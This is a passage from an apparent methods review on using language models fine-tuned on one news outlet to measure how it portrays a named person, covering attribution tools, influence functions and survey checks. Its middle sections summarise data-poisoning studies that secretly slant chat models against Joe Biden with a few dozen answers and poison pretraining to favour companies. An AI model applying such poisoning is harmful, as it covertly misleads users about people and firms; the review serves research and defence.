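This comparison has to use articles that the researcher kept out of training. Otherwise a model that repeats its training text will match its own outlet for that reason alone. Masking the names and using the same number of sentences about Doe from each outlet make the comparison fairer.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the books of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. For each author, they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 643,041 tokens of that author's books and held back one book. They then measured every model's loss on every held-back book, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The model with the lowest loss on a book was always the one trained on the same author.

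Loss also works for outlet models, and it requires neither a similarity threshold nor generated text. The researcher feeds held-out sentences about Doe from every outlet into every model and compares the losses. But a low loss may reflect house style, so an outlet model could have its lowest loss on its own newspaper without having learned anything about Doe. When Stropkay and colleagues replaced the content words with a placeholder, leaving only words such as "the" and "of", the models still reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. With only the content words, they distinguished six. Counting the loss only on the words that describe Doe reduces the influence of house style.

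### When the newspaper is quoting someone

The true positives that Srivatsa and Srinivasa print include these four, with the names masked as in the study:

| The model's description | What the nearest article sentence contains |
|---|---|
| Entity K is able to bring people "on the path of development" | K's own claim that better economic management could take ordinary people forward "on the path of progress" |
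| Entity I is the new Chief of State | A speaker's remark that people want I to get the post |
| Entity H is under house arrest | A question about whether H is under house arrest |
| Entity D has a strong personality | A comment that D personified authoritarianism |

The first case presents a politician's claim about economic policy as one of the politician's qualities. The next two present a wish and a question as facts. The last turns harsh criticism into something close to a compliment.

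In 11 of the 26 matches among the printed examples, the article sentence attributes its content to a speaker or an unnamed source. The researchers chose these examples, so the proportion isn't an estimate for all the output, but it is high enough to worry about.

The study does compare the sentiment of each true positive with that of its match. For the two prompts that did best against the articles, the average difference was between 0.02 and 0.18, which the researchers call marginal. They don't say whether they averaged the signed differences. If they did, shifts from criticism to praise would cancel out shifts in the other direction. Comparing sentiment can't catch the first case in the table anyway, because K's claim and the model's description are both favourable.

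A better check is to record who is speaking in each matched sentence: the newspaper, the person described, an ally or an opponent. A researcher can do this by hand for a few hundred matches. Alternatively, they can delete quotations from the articles and train the model again. If it still describes Doe as "stubborn", the description doesn't depend on the quotations. Deleting everything between quotation marks is easy but misses sentences such as "He said that Doe was stubborn", so the deletion also needs a rule for reported speech.

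Newspapers also choose whom to quote, and one that quotes only Doe's enemies portrays her unfavourably even if its reporters never criticise her themselves. Reporting the results with and without quotations shows how much of the portrayal comes from the people quoted.

### Searching the articles without a model

If researchers have to read the articles to interpret a description, it's reasonable to ask why they need the model. Searching the articles for "Doe" and scoring the sentences that mention the name takes less work, and each sentence can be traced to its article.

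Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with their partisan tweet models. In April 2020, the American National Election Studies, an academic survey project, had asked 3,080 adults to rate 16 people and 14 groups from 0 to 100. The researchers tried to predict whether Republicans or Democrats had given each person or group the higher average rating. They generated 1,000 tweets about each one from each party's model, scored the tweets' sentiment and picked the party with the higher average. For the search baseline, they scored real tweets that contained the name.

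| Method | Correct, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Tuned models, "X is the" (average of five runs) | 29.2 (97.3%) |
| Search by surname | 28 (93.3%) |
| GPT-3 without tuning, best prompt | 28 (93.3%) |
| Tuned models, "X is a" (average of five runs) | 27.4 (91.3%) |
| Search by full name | 26 (86.7%) |
| Tuned models, name only (average of five runs) | 25.4 (84.7%) |
| Answering "Democrats" every time | 21 (70%) |

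The best tuned models beat the surname search by about one item, and with two of the four prompts they did worse than the search. The search got "illegal immigrants" and "big business" wrong, and the tuned models missed "White people", but both methods got all 16 public figures right. The test therefore provides no evidence that, for named people, a tuned model is better than a search.

The test was also easy because most of the 16 are politicians, and it isn't hard to guess which party prefers a politician like Joe Biden. Two newspapers with similar politics would be a much harder test, and might show a difference between the methods.

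Copying probably explains part of the search's success. Jiang and colleagues searched the training data for tweets their models had generated from the prompt "X is the" and found 65% of the Republican model's tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's. To reduce this repetition, they suggest making fewer passes through the training text (they used ten) and avoiding greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0. But they report sampling these responses at temperature 1, so the ten passes are the more likely cause.

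A study that trains a language model on one outlet's articles should report what share of the model's descriptions appear word for word in those articles. These copies are still evidence of what the outlet prints, but a text search would have found them without training a model.

A model has an advantage when the relevant sentences are hard to find by keyword. Jiang and colleagues lost two items when they searched by full name rather than by surname, because many tweets use a shorter name. A model can learn that "Biden" and "Joe Biden" are the same person. It can also respond to a question that no article answers directly. But when there are fewer sentences to count, the answer depends more on the model's generalisation and there is less text to check it against.

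It makes sense to search the outlet's articles for sentences about Doe first, and to score them with the same sentiment judge as the generated sentences. If the two results agree, the search result is better to publish because readers can inspect the sentences. If they disagree, reading a sample should show whether the search missed relevant text or the model added something that isn't in the articles.

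Jiang and several co-workers later built the Bridging Dictionary, a tool that relies more on counting and covers 796 politically charged terms (EBanks and Jain, 2026, *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*). Each entry combines usage and sentiment statistics for the two sides with real examples and a summary written by a language model. According to the entry for "terrorists", Fox News accounts for 78% of the usage and MSNBC for 22%, and MSNBC also applies the word to participants in the January 6 Capitol riot. The summary helps readers interpret the data, but sceptical users can consult the counts and examples directly.

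### Checks against surveys and ratings

The best evidence that a tuned model can beat counting comes from Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They fine-tuned BERT on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR), typically a few hundred articles. They turned Pew Research Center survey questions into fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as one saying that it was "___" to close most businesses. For each answer, they added up the tuned model's probabilities for the answer and its synonyms, then divided the total by the untuned model's probability for the answer. They compared these scores with the share of each outlet's audience that had chosen the answer.

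| Model | Correlation with survey answers |
|---|---|
| BERT tuned on the outlet's news | 0.458 |
| BERT without tuning | 0.274 |
| Three-word-sequence model of the same news | 0.237 |

The tuned BERT did clearly better than the three-word-sequence model, which estimates the next word from the two before it and so is close to pure counting. But that model is a weak form of counting. Searching for relevant sentences and scoring their sentiment, as in the tweet study, would have been a stronger baseline. The tuned model's lead also depended on the synonyms. Its correlation fell to 0.190 when the researchers used only the exact answer word.

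It is unclear how much of the 0.458 correlation reflects differences between outlets, because it pools all the questions and audiences. If most Americans thought closures were necessary, a model that favoured "necessary" would score well for every audience, whichever outlet it was trained on. As with the generated descriptions, a stricter test would be to check whether the Fox News model predicts Fox News viewers' answers better than CNN viewers'.

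Even a good result on that test would concern readers' opinions, not the outlet's portrayal. People choose news that suits them, and Chu and colleagues stress that they don't measure causality. They also found that the method works much better for some subjects than for others. On consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but −0.265 for questions about how respondents' own finances had changed. This difference seems sensible, because people know about their own finances without reading the news.

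Ratings of the outlets themselves are a more direct check. In *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021) trained a separate set of word vectors for each of 47 US news outlets. In each set, they drew a line from terms for one political side to terms for the other, using party labels or the names of senators, presidents and journalists. They then measured where 526 positive and negative words for personality traits fell along the line. An outlet gets a left-leaning score if its positive trait words fall towards the Democratic end.

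These scores correlated above 0.7 with the outlets' political ratings from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. The result held for all six sets of terms and with other word lists. Each score uses only one outlet's vectors, so the method avoids the alignment step that caused trouble when Spinde and colleagues compared HuffPost with Breitbart.

A correlation of 0.7 means that the scores account for about half the variation in the ratings, which is good for a method that takes so little work. But this result describes averages over many names, so it doesn't show that a finding about one person is reliable. Rozado and al-Gharbi found that one left-leaning outlet strongly associated the word "illegal" with conservatives. They couldn't tell whether the outlet was accusing conservatives of breaking the law or quoting their complaints about illegal immigration. They also point out that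 there is no neutral point to measure from, because a politician may be described in negative words for behaving badly.

Researchers could run the same check on outlet models by computing the gap in favourability between the two parties' politicians for each outlet and correlating the gaps with the ratings. But with only four or seven outlets, even a high correlation could easily be due to chance.

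### Tracing a description to its sources

Text-matching tools can help find training sentences that a single description may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its entire training data, which is up to 4.6 trillion tokens for the OLMo models. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. The system finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the rarest wording and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Liu and colleagues warn against reading these documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

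Exact matching misses paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows words to be changed, added or dropped, and still searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. Near-matches need careful reading because they can differ in meaning. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity score of about 0.62.

One newspaper's articles come to a few hundred megabytes, which an ordinary search program can handle on a laptop. BM25, a standard choice, ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's output to its training data, tested BM25 on facts from the model Pythia-1b. BM25's top 50 results included 78% of the training examples that supported a fact, compared with 11% to 23% for methods based on the model's parameters.

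Those other methods try to measure cause. Many of them use *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on an output would change if a training text had been absent. The usual formula is

influence = *g*<sub>output</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>text</sub>

Here *g*<sub>output</sub> and *g*<sub>text</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the output and the loss on the training text. Each gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. *H* describes how those gradients change as the parameters change. If both losses respond to the parameters in a similar way, the text gets a high score. Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a large model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

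The shared-name problem also arises here. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on facts that link two names, such as Paris being the capital of France. They first confirmed that a model trained without the supporting sentences failed to learn the fact. Among the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact, 66% contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Sindlinger and colleagues note that some of this is reasonable, because sentences with one name are far more common and may affect the model's guesses. But a researcher who traces "Jane Doe is stubborn" should expect many sentences that mention Doe and have nothing to do with her stubbornness.

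Tracing a description to its source articles is harder when many articles repeat the same information, as they do in newspapers. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents recovered by TRAK, an influence method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share recovered by EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45, while BM25 still performed well.

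Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the usual training penalty, −ln *p*. Its gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so a token the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the score, even if it states the fact. At the 90% probabilities typical of the 2023 recipe's second round, the factor would shrink a token's contribution to a tenth. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

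Much of the research on tracing a model's output to its training data uses short answers to handcrafted prompts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces whole sentences that the model generated, which are closer to the descriptions an outlet study would need to trace.

Researchers who train their own outlet models have access to a more accurate method. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, released free software for several tracing methods and tested them on a fine-tuned GPT-2. They compared each method's predictions with what happened when they retrained the model 400 times:

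| Method | Correlation with the effect of retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run, so it needs records that the software saves during training. Nobody can apply it to the original training of a model downloaded from the internet, but it can be used when fine-tuning on one newspaper. It takes more computing time than the other methods, though training only an adapter reduces that time. Quirke and colleagues advise using the closest method to MAGIC that the budget allows.

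Deleting the suspected sentences and training again is the most convincing test, whatever tracing method was used to find them. Palakodety and colleagues did this when they removed every comment containing "vote for Modi". For Doe, a researcher might remove the 200 sentences that seem most responsible for "stubborn" and measure how far the word's probability falls. The test needs a control that removes 200 other sentences about Doe, because losing any text about her could change the result. Quirke and colleagues used a random control when they traced a model's knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest influence raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

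## How much text it takes, and what else shapes the description

Deleting 200 sentences about Jane Doe shows how much a model's description of her depends on them. Anyone planning a study also needs to know how many sentences about her an outlet must print before a model trained on it describes her differently. Nobody appears to have measured this for a named person and a single newspaper. The closest studies covered social groups, China's leaders and institutions, Joe Biden, and pairs of companies. In those studies, the amount of text that made a difference ranged from 26 short texts to several thousand articles.

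### Social groups and a thousand articles

In 2021, Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned five models of BERT's generation on news. They used 4,354 articles from each of five sources, which AllSides rated from far left to far right: the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. They trained each model for one pass over its articles, then compared the words the models produced for social groups before and after fine-tuning.

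The clearest contrast was in the words a model called RoBERTa associated with the police. After training on the New Yorker, these included "cold", "unreliable", "deadly" and "inept", while after training on Fox News they included "polite", "loyal", "cautious" and "exceptional". RoBERTa's associations changed less overall than those of the other four models. Such shifts were already visible after training on a quarter of the articles, or about 1,000.

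Planning a study of Doe around 1,000 articles would be a mistake. Police, unlike most politicians, appear in a newspaper almost every day, so 1,000 articles could easily contain hundreds of sentences about the police and two about her. Choenni and colleagues also say they studied only a few interesting examples, and warn against drawing hard conclusions about the newspapers from them.

Some of the shifts probably reflect what was in the news more than anyone's opinion. After training on Reuters, BERT associated Russia with being good at hacking and no longer associated Romania with being good at gymnastics. "Racist" became a typical word for White Americans after training on either the Guardian or Breitbart, but not after training on any of the other three sources. These two outlets are politically opposed and presumably use the word in writing about White Americans to make different points.

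Training on fewer articles did not always change a model less. The researchers used a dictionary of emotions to turn the words describing each group into a profile of anger, fear, trust and so on. They measured overall change by how much fine-tuning shifted the groups' profiles relative to one another. The size of the shift often depended more on the kind of group than on the number of articles. Some of it may be noise, because the measure includes all shifts, even those unrelated to the source.

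The choice of model mattered too. Before fine-tuning, the base and large versions of the same model had almost unrelated emotion profiles, although both had learned from the same text. The highest correlation between any two models was only 0.44. The researchers never fine-tuned the large versions, so we don't know whether training on news would have shifted both sizes in the same direction. An outlet study can reduce the risk that its findings hold for only one model by repeating its main comparison on a second one.

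### Three kinds of Chinese text

In the best-controlled experiment so far, Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 2 13b on scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news and general web pages, all in Chinese. The scripted and unscripted articles came from the same pool of about a million articles in 46 official and commercial newspapers. The researchers matched each scripted article with an unscripted one from the same year, on a similar topic and of similar length. The web pages were also of similar length, and they removed any that resembled the state's text.

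The three copies and the base model then had the same short chat training in English, so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with the base model's and chose the one more favourable to the country in the question. Each comparison helps rule out a different explanation for the scripted model's answers:

| Comparison | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Scripted news against the base model with the same chat training | The chat training made the answers more favourable |
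| Scripted news against general Chinese web text | Any additional Chinese text would have the same effect |
| Scripted news against unscripted news | Any state-controlled news on these topics would have the same effect |
| Questions about China against questions about five other countries | The model became kinder to every government |

The third comparison is the most useful but the least exact. The topic categories were broad, such as "business and finance" or "local politics", and the dates matched only by year, so scripted articles could cover more flattering events than their partners as well as use more flattering words. Separating the choice of stories from the wording is a familiar problem in studying one newspaper.

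GPT-4o rated the answers of the model trained on 6,400 scripted examples as more favourable than the base model's on almost 80% of the questions about China, or about 115 of 144. If training had made no difference, we would expect about 72. This percentage doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, and scripted news again raised favourability more than the other two kinds of text did.

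The models' answers could differ a great deal after the full 64,000 examples. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the model trained on web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no but described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

Judging by the study's list of prompts, only 45 of the 144 questions name a person, such as whether Mao Zedong or Xi Jinping is a good leader, a great leader or a dictator. The other 99 are about the country or institutions such as its courts and local governments. Because the 80% covers all 144 questions, it could in principle arise even if the model had become more favourable on just 16 of the 45 about leaders. That is unlikely, but the 80% is still weaker evidence about named people than about the full set of questions.

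The researchers first tested the models after 6,400 examples, so a smaller number might have been enough. Each example held at most 512 tokens, for a total of at most 3.3 million. The 282 MB newspaper collection described earlier is over twenty times as large. Most newspapers therefore have enough text to shift a model on some subject, though they may have too few sentences about Doe.

The finding also held with a smaller adapter and with the newer Llama 3.1. These repeats are valuable because the study's error bars reflect the choice of questions but not variation between training runs.

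Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. The effect was weaker in English. A model trained on a foreign-language newspaper is best tested with prompts in that language, because English prompts could miss much of the shift.

### From the experiment to commercial models

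In the paper's other five studies, Waight and colleagues examined whether something similar has already happened to the models people use. They looked for long overlaps between the state's scripted or curated news and 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found matches for 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

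Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the state's phrasing reached the collection through other websites, so a developer who blocked the official newspapers would still train on much of it.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did so at least as often as with common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, which suggests that they were trained on state media.

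In the next test, commercial models were asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on other questions. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

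The researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Ordinary citizens might also write more favourably about a government in its own language, whoever controls the newspapers.

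Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. On their project website, Waight and colleagues also present replications of the phrase-completion, language and cross-country tests with models that were current when the paper came out in 2026.

Waight and colleagues argue that state influence on the training data best explains their six studies taken together, though they don't treat any single study as decisive. They also warn that their training experiment may not imitate commercial training well, because the scripted news was the last Chinese text the model saw and later text tends to have more influence. That is a fair objection to using the experiment as evidence about ChatGPT, but it matters much less for a model trained on one news outlet, because the outlet's articles also come last.

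A bigger obstacle to applying the result to one newspaper is that many outlets publish the same scripted news, which effectively comes from one author. The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. Scripted Chinese news fits this description well, particularly for Llama 2, which was trained on very little Chinese text.

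We should expect a smaller shift from the same number of tokens when the outlet is an English-language newspaper. Its reporters and columnists choose their own words, it quotes people who disagree, and the base model has already seen plenty of English text about the same politicians. Nobody has run the three-way comparison on a single outlet, so we don't know how much smaller the shift would be.

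### A few dozen examples about one politician

A model needs very little training text to change how it describes someone if the text is all about that person and takes the same form as the test. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, studied how someone might secretly slant a chat model. They took the 52,000 instructions and answers used to train the chat model Alpaca and replaced a small number with unfavourable answers about Joe Biden. With 26 such answers, the share of the model's responses that were negative about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52, it rose to 40%, and with 520 to 44.5%. Doubling that number made no further difference.

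The study also included a model trained on 520 ordinary answers about Biden. Only 0.5% of its responses were negative, so more text about Biden was not enough by itself to produce the change.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, imagined a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects too many articles from one side. Of their 5,000 training examples, 25 to 100 were answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, and the rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias on questions about Biden that they had not seen in training.

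In tests of 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally picked up the slant faster. This relationship was statistically significant only from the fourth pass onward, and in the Gemma 2 family the smaller versions learned more. Size is therefore not a reliable guide to how much of the slant a particular base model will pick up.

Neither study used real journalism. Another language model wrote the slanted answers, all of them were about Biden, and the test questions had the same form as the training examples. A newspaper mentions a politician in passing, quotes both sides, and reports facts that don't reflect on anyone's character. A hundred sentences from its articles should therefore change a model's description of a politician less than a hundred of these slanted answers would.

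| Study | Subject | Training text | Smallest amount reported to have an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choenni and colleagues | Social groups | News articles | About 1,000 articles |
| Waight and colleagues | China's leaders and institutions | Scripted news | 6,400 examples, the first point tested |
| Yan and colleagues | Joe Biden | Slanted answers | 26 answers |
| Bowen and colleagues | Joe Biden | Slanted answers | Between 25 and 100 answers |

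The table can't show the minimum amount of text needed about Doe, but a researcher can find it by experiment, for example by training several models on the same outlet with 0, 25, 100 and 400 sentences about her. Adding other sentences from the outlet keeps the number of tokens the same for every model. If "stubborn" becomes more likely at each step, the sentences about Doe are probably responsible. If the word is just as likely in the model trained without them, it comes from the outlet's general style or from fine-tuning itself.

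Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects the training data doesn't cover. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained models to prefer certain sports teams and found that their answers to many political questions changed as well. The changes had no clear liberal or conservative direction, and the models became somewhat less coherent. So if a model describes Doe differently after training on a newspaper, that is weak evidence that the newspaper's coverage caused the change until the researcher has also tried unrelated text, as Waight and colleagues did with their web pages.

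### What the base model already associates with a name

A base model has usually met a politician's name before the newspaper's articles arrive. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested how strongly models connect an ordinary first name with a famous person. They gave the largest GPT-2 four prompts ending in "Donald" and recorded the probability that "Trump" came next:

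| Prompt | Probability of "Trump" |
|---|---|
| "Donald" | 70.8% |
| "A new report from CNN says that Donald" | 99.0% |
| "A newly published biography of Donald" | 93.2% |
| "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald" | 34.1% |

In the last prompt, Donald is obviously somebody's friend, but the model still gave "Trump" a probability of about one in three. Context can also change which famous person a name suggests. The model continued "Marco" with "Rubio" after the words about CNN and with "Polo" after the words about a biography.

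The association affected descriptions too. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue "Donald is a" 50 times, did the same for other common first names, and scored how negative the continuations were. In the medium-sized GPT-2, which Srivatsa and colleagues later trained on news, "Donald" had the most negative score. It averaged 0.63, compared with 0.35 for a typical name, a gap of about three and a half standard deviations. "Bernie" and "Hillary" were also among the ten most negative. The scores measure the tone of the whole continuation, so some of the negativity could come from unpleasant events in the text rather than a negative view of the person.

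The training text affected how often a model completed the first name of someone in the news with that person's surname. Averaged over the four prompts, the largest GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, did so for 45% of the names. A model trained on Wikipedia did so for 15%, and one trained on fiction for 5%.

These associations can also affect outlet studies. If a newspaper covers a little-known councillor called Donald Smith, the outlet model may describe him negatively because of his first name, not because of the newspaper's coverage. Shwartz and colleagues tested first names alone, so it is uncertain how much of the effect remains when a surname follows. Generating descriptions of a few invented people called Donald would show whether there is a problem.

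It seems natural to expect that famous people are harder to shift than obscure ones. Suppose a model simply kept a tally of the words it had seen after each name. Before fine-tuning, it has seen 500 descriptions of an obscure politician and 500,000 of a famous one, and "stubborn" makes up 2% of both. The newspaper then adds 500 descriptions of each, with "stubborn" at 20%:

- Obscure politician: (10 + 100) ÷ 1,000 = 11%
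- Famous politician: (10,000 + 100) ÷ 500,500 = 2.02%

Text seen late in training can outweigh a much larger amount of earlier text, so a real model's description of someone isn't a simple tally of what it was trained on. Biden is one of the most written-about people in the world, yet the description of him shifted after 26 examples. Fame evidently doesn't prevent concentrated, slanted text from changing a description. It may still matter when the slant is weak and mixed, as it is in a newspaper, but this is only a hypothesis.

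Yan and colleagues propose something similar, that models change more easily on topics with less text in their original training. They point out that 520 slanted answers had a much larger effect on OpenAI, then a fairly recent subject, than on abortion, which people have argued about for decades. Their own results suggest a simpler explanation. The last column below shows how often the model that wrote the slanted answers was negative when instructed to be:

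| Topic | Negative before | Negative after 520 slanted answers | Model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 34% |

On every topic, the trained model ended up about as negative as its source. The training answers about abortion were probably much less negative than those about OpenAI, and the trained model matched both closely. Earlier exposure to the topic may have made no difference.

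A fairer test would hold the newspaper's text fixed and change only the name. A researcher could take 500 sentences about a famous politician, make one copy with an obscure politician's name and another with an invented name, and train a model on each version. The sentences would have to leave out details that identify the famous politician, such as an office or a spouse. If fame makes a model's description of a person harder to change, the description should change least under the famous name. With OLMo 2, whose training data is public, the researcher could also count how often each name appeared in that data.

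### Whether later training removes the slant

Chat training could weaken a slant that a base model has already learned. The clearest recent test concerns companies. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave the models chat training that contained none of these passages. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models preferred the favoured company than models of the same size without the passages, when the passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens:

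| Parameters | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before chat training, the slant was about equally strong in models of every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept 40% of it and the largest kept 14%. The results average three pairs of companies with 20 test questions each, so the remaining 2.6 points could be noise. The passages in the table looked like chat transcripts. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which makes the text a little more like an article, the largest model kept none of the slant (−0.3).

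The amount of slanted text made surprisingly little difference. In the largest model before chat training, the effect was 11.2 points when slanted passages made up 0.001% of the training text, 18.7 points at 0.01% and 19.0 at 0.1%. Even the smallest share was about 520,000 tokens. Since the researchers used only 40 short passages for each pair, each passage must have appeared a few hundred times. Newspapers rarely repeat a passage that often, except in agency copy and standard page text.

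Other evidence suggests that the effects of text used early in training can last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the original training text portrayed AI systems, then gave every model the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline. The study tested the models' own behavior, which training may affect differently from their descriptions of an aircraft manufacturer or a politician.

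In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the favourable view of China's government also survived chat training, but they used only 6,706 examples, far fewer than a commercial model gets. When they repeated the experiment with the same examples translated into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Chat training may therefore weaken a slant more when it is in the same language as the slanted text, as it would be for an English newspaper and ordinary English chat training.

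No published experiment seems to have tested whether safety training removes a newspaper's view of a named person. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) checks how well changes to a model persist for 261 public figures, but the changes concern the figures' own views on political issues. A model could learn that Doe supports a tax cut and still describe her as favorably or unfavorably as before.

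Even if the slant disappears completely after chat training, Tam's results suggest that it may be hidden rather than removed. A study that needs an outlet model that can hold a conversation should measure how the model describes Doe before and after chat training. It should also give the same chat training to a copy of the base model that was not trained on the newspaper, because chat training alone can change how a model describes her.

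## How a learned slant reaches later uses, and what to check first

Readers are more likely to encounter an outlet model's output as a headline, a summary or a decision to remove a comment than to prompt the model with "Jane Doe is a very". The evidence that a slant carries over to these uses is strongest for classifiers, but it mostly concerns general political leaning. The evidence about named people consists largely of single examples.

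### Drafts and headlines

In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) imagined an attacker who controls a news aggregator and rewrites its stories with a slant. They fine-tuned one small GPT-2 on 85,664 left-leaning articles from US outlets and another on 44,004 right-leaning ones. They also fine-tuned GROVER, a model that generates whole articles with headlines and bylines. The slant evidently carried over into full-length text, since 24 people who read generated articles noticed a bias 92% of the time, though they gave it the correct rating only 63% of the time.

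Gupta and colleagues report little about how the models treated particular people, but their word counts are suggestive. The words that best separated left-leaning from right-leaning articles were mostly names, such as "Ivanka Trump" and "Netanyahu". Words with an obvious tone, such as "suspicion", could be about equally common on both sides. The researchers conclude that the two sides use the same sentiment words about different people. A newsroom that checks its drafts only for harsh language could therefore miss a slant.

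*Qbias* gives an example using one prompt about one very famous man. After "Donald Trump is a", the model trained on right-leaning headlines produced "hero" and the one trained on left-leaning headlines produced "fraud".

Drafts can also lean one way when nobody has tuned the model on an outlet. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from journalists' summaries of 2,100 real ones. They scored each article as the probability that it was right-wing minus the probability that it was left-wing, then subtracted the original article's score. The chat models showed a consistent political bias, while the base models behaved quite differently. Audits of commercial models by Waight and colleagues also suggest that a model can lean without being tuned on an outlet. If a newsroom finds a slant in its drafts, the slant may come from the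 model it started with rather than from its own archive.

Some newsrooms already use language models to draft stories. At Cleveland.com, a rewrite desk turns reporters' material into stories with an in-house version of ChatGPT supplied by the site's parent company, Advance Local, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

### Summaries that name people

Summaries can be slanted too, although they look safer than drafts because they can be checked against the source. The errors that matter for Doe are an added description and a missing reply. If a report says that an opponent called her reckless, a bad summary may call her reckless without attributing the word to the opponent, or leave out her answer.

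The evidence here comes from general-purpose assistants, not models trained on one outlet. The BBC tested four assistants on questions about the news and found problems in about half the answers. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) in *Q&A with Peter Archer* that the errors included conflating opinion with fact. In June and July 2025, 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 further answers. The resulting BBC/EBU toolkit has separate headings for unverifiable sourcing claims, inappropriate tone and over-confident tone, which makes it a useful checklist for a summarising tool, though it does not measure slant towards individuals.

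One AI summary described right-wing coverage of the US congressman Jim Jordan as "generally favorable". Jakub Leps of Newsmatics explains in Editor and Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage* how a reporter can trace such a phrase back to the articles behind it. A few opinion pieces, or one story published under several mastheads, can make the pattern look broader than it is. Opinion columns and agency copy have the same effect in a training collection.

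### Classifiers built on a tuned model

Developers often build classifiers on top of a language model, for example to flag hateful comments or false claims. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced a slant from the training text to the classifier's decisions. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on six collections of similar size, which covered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news and the forum site Reddit. They first filtered out potentially hateful text, to see how the remaining text affects a model.

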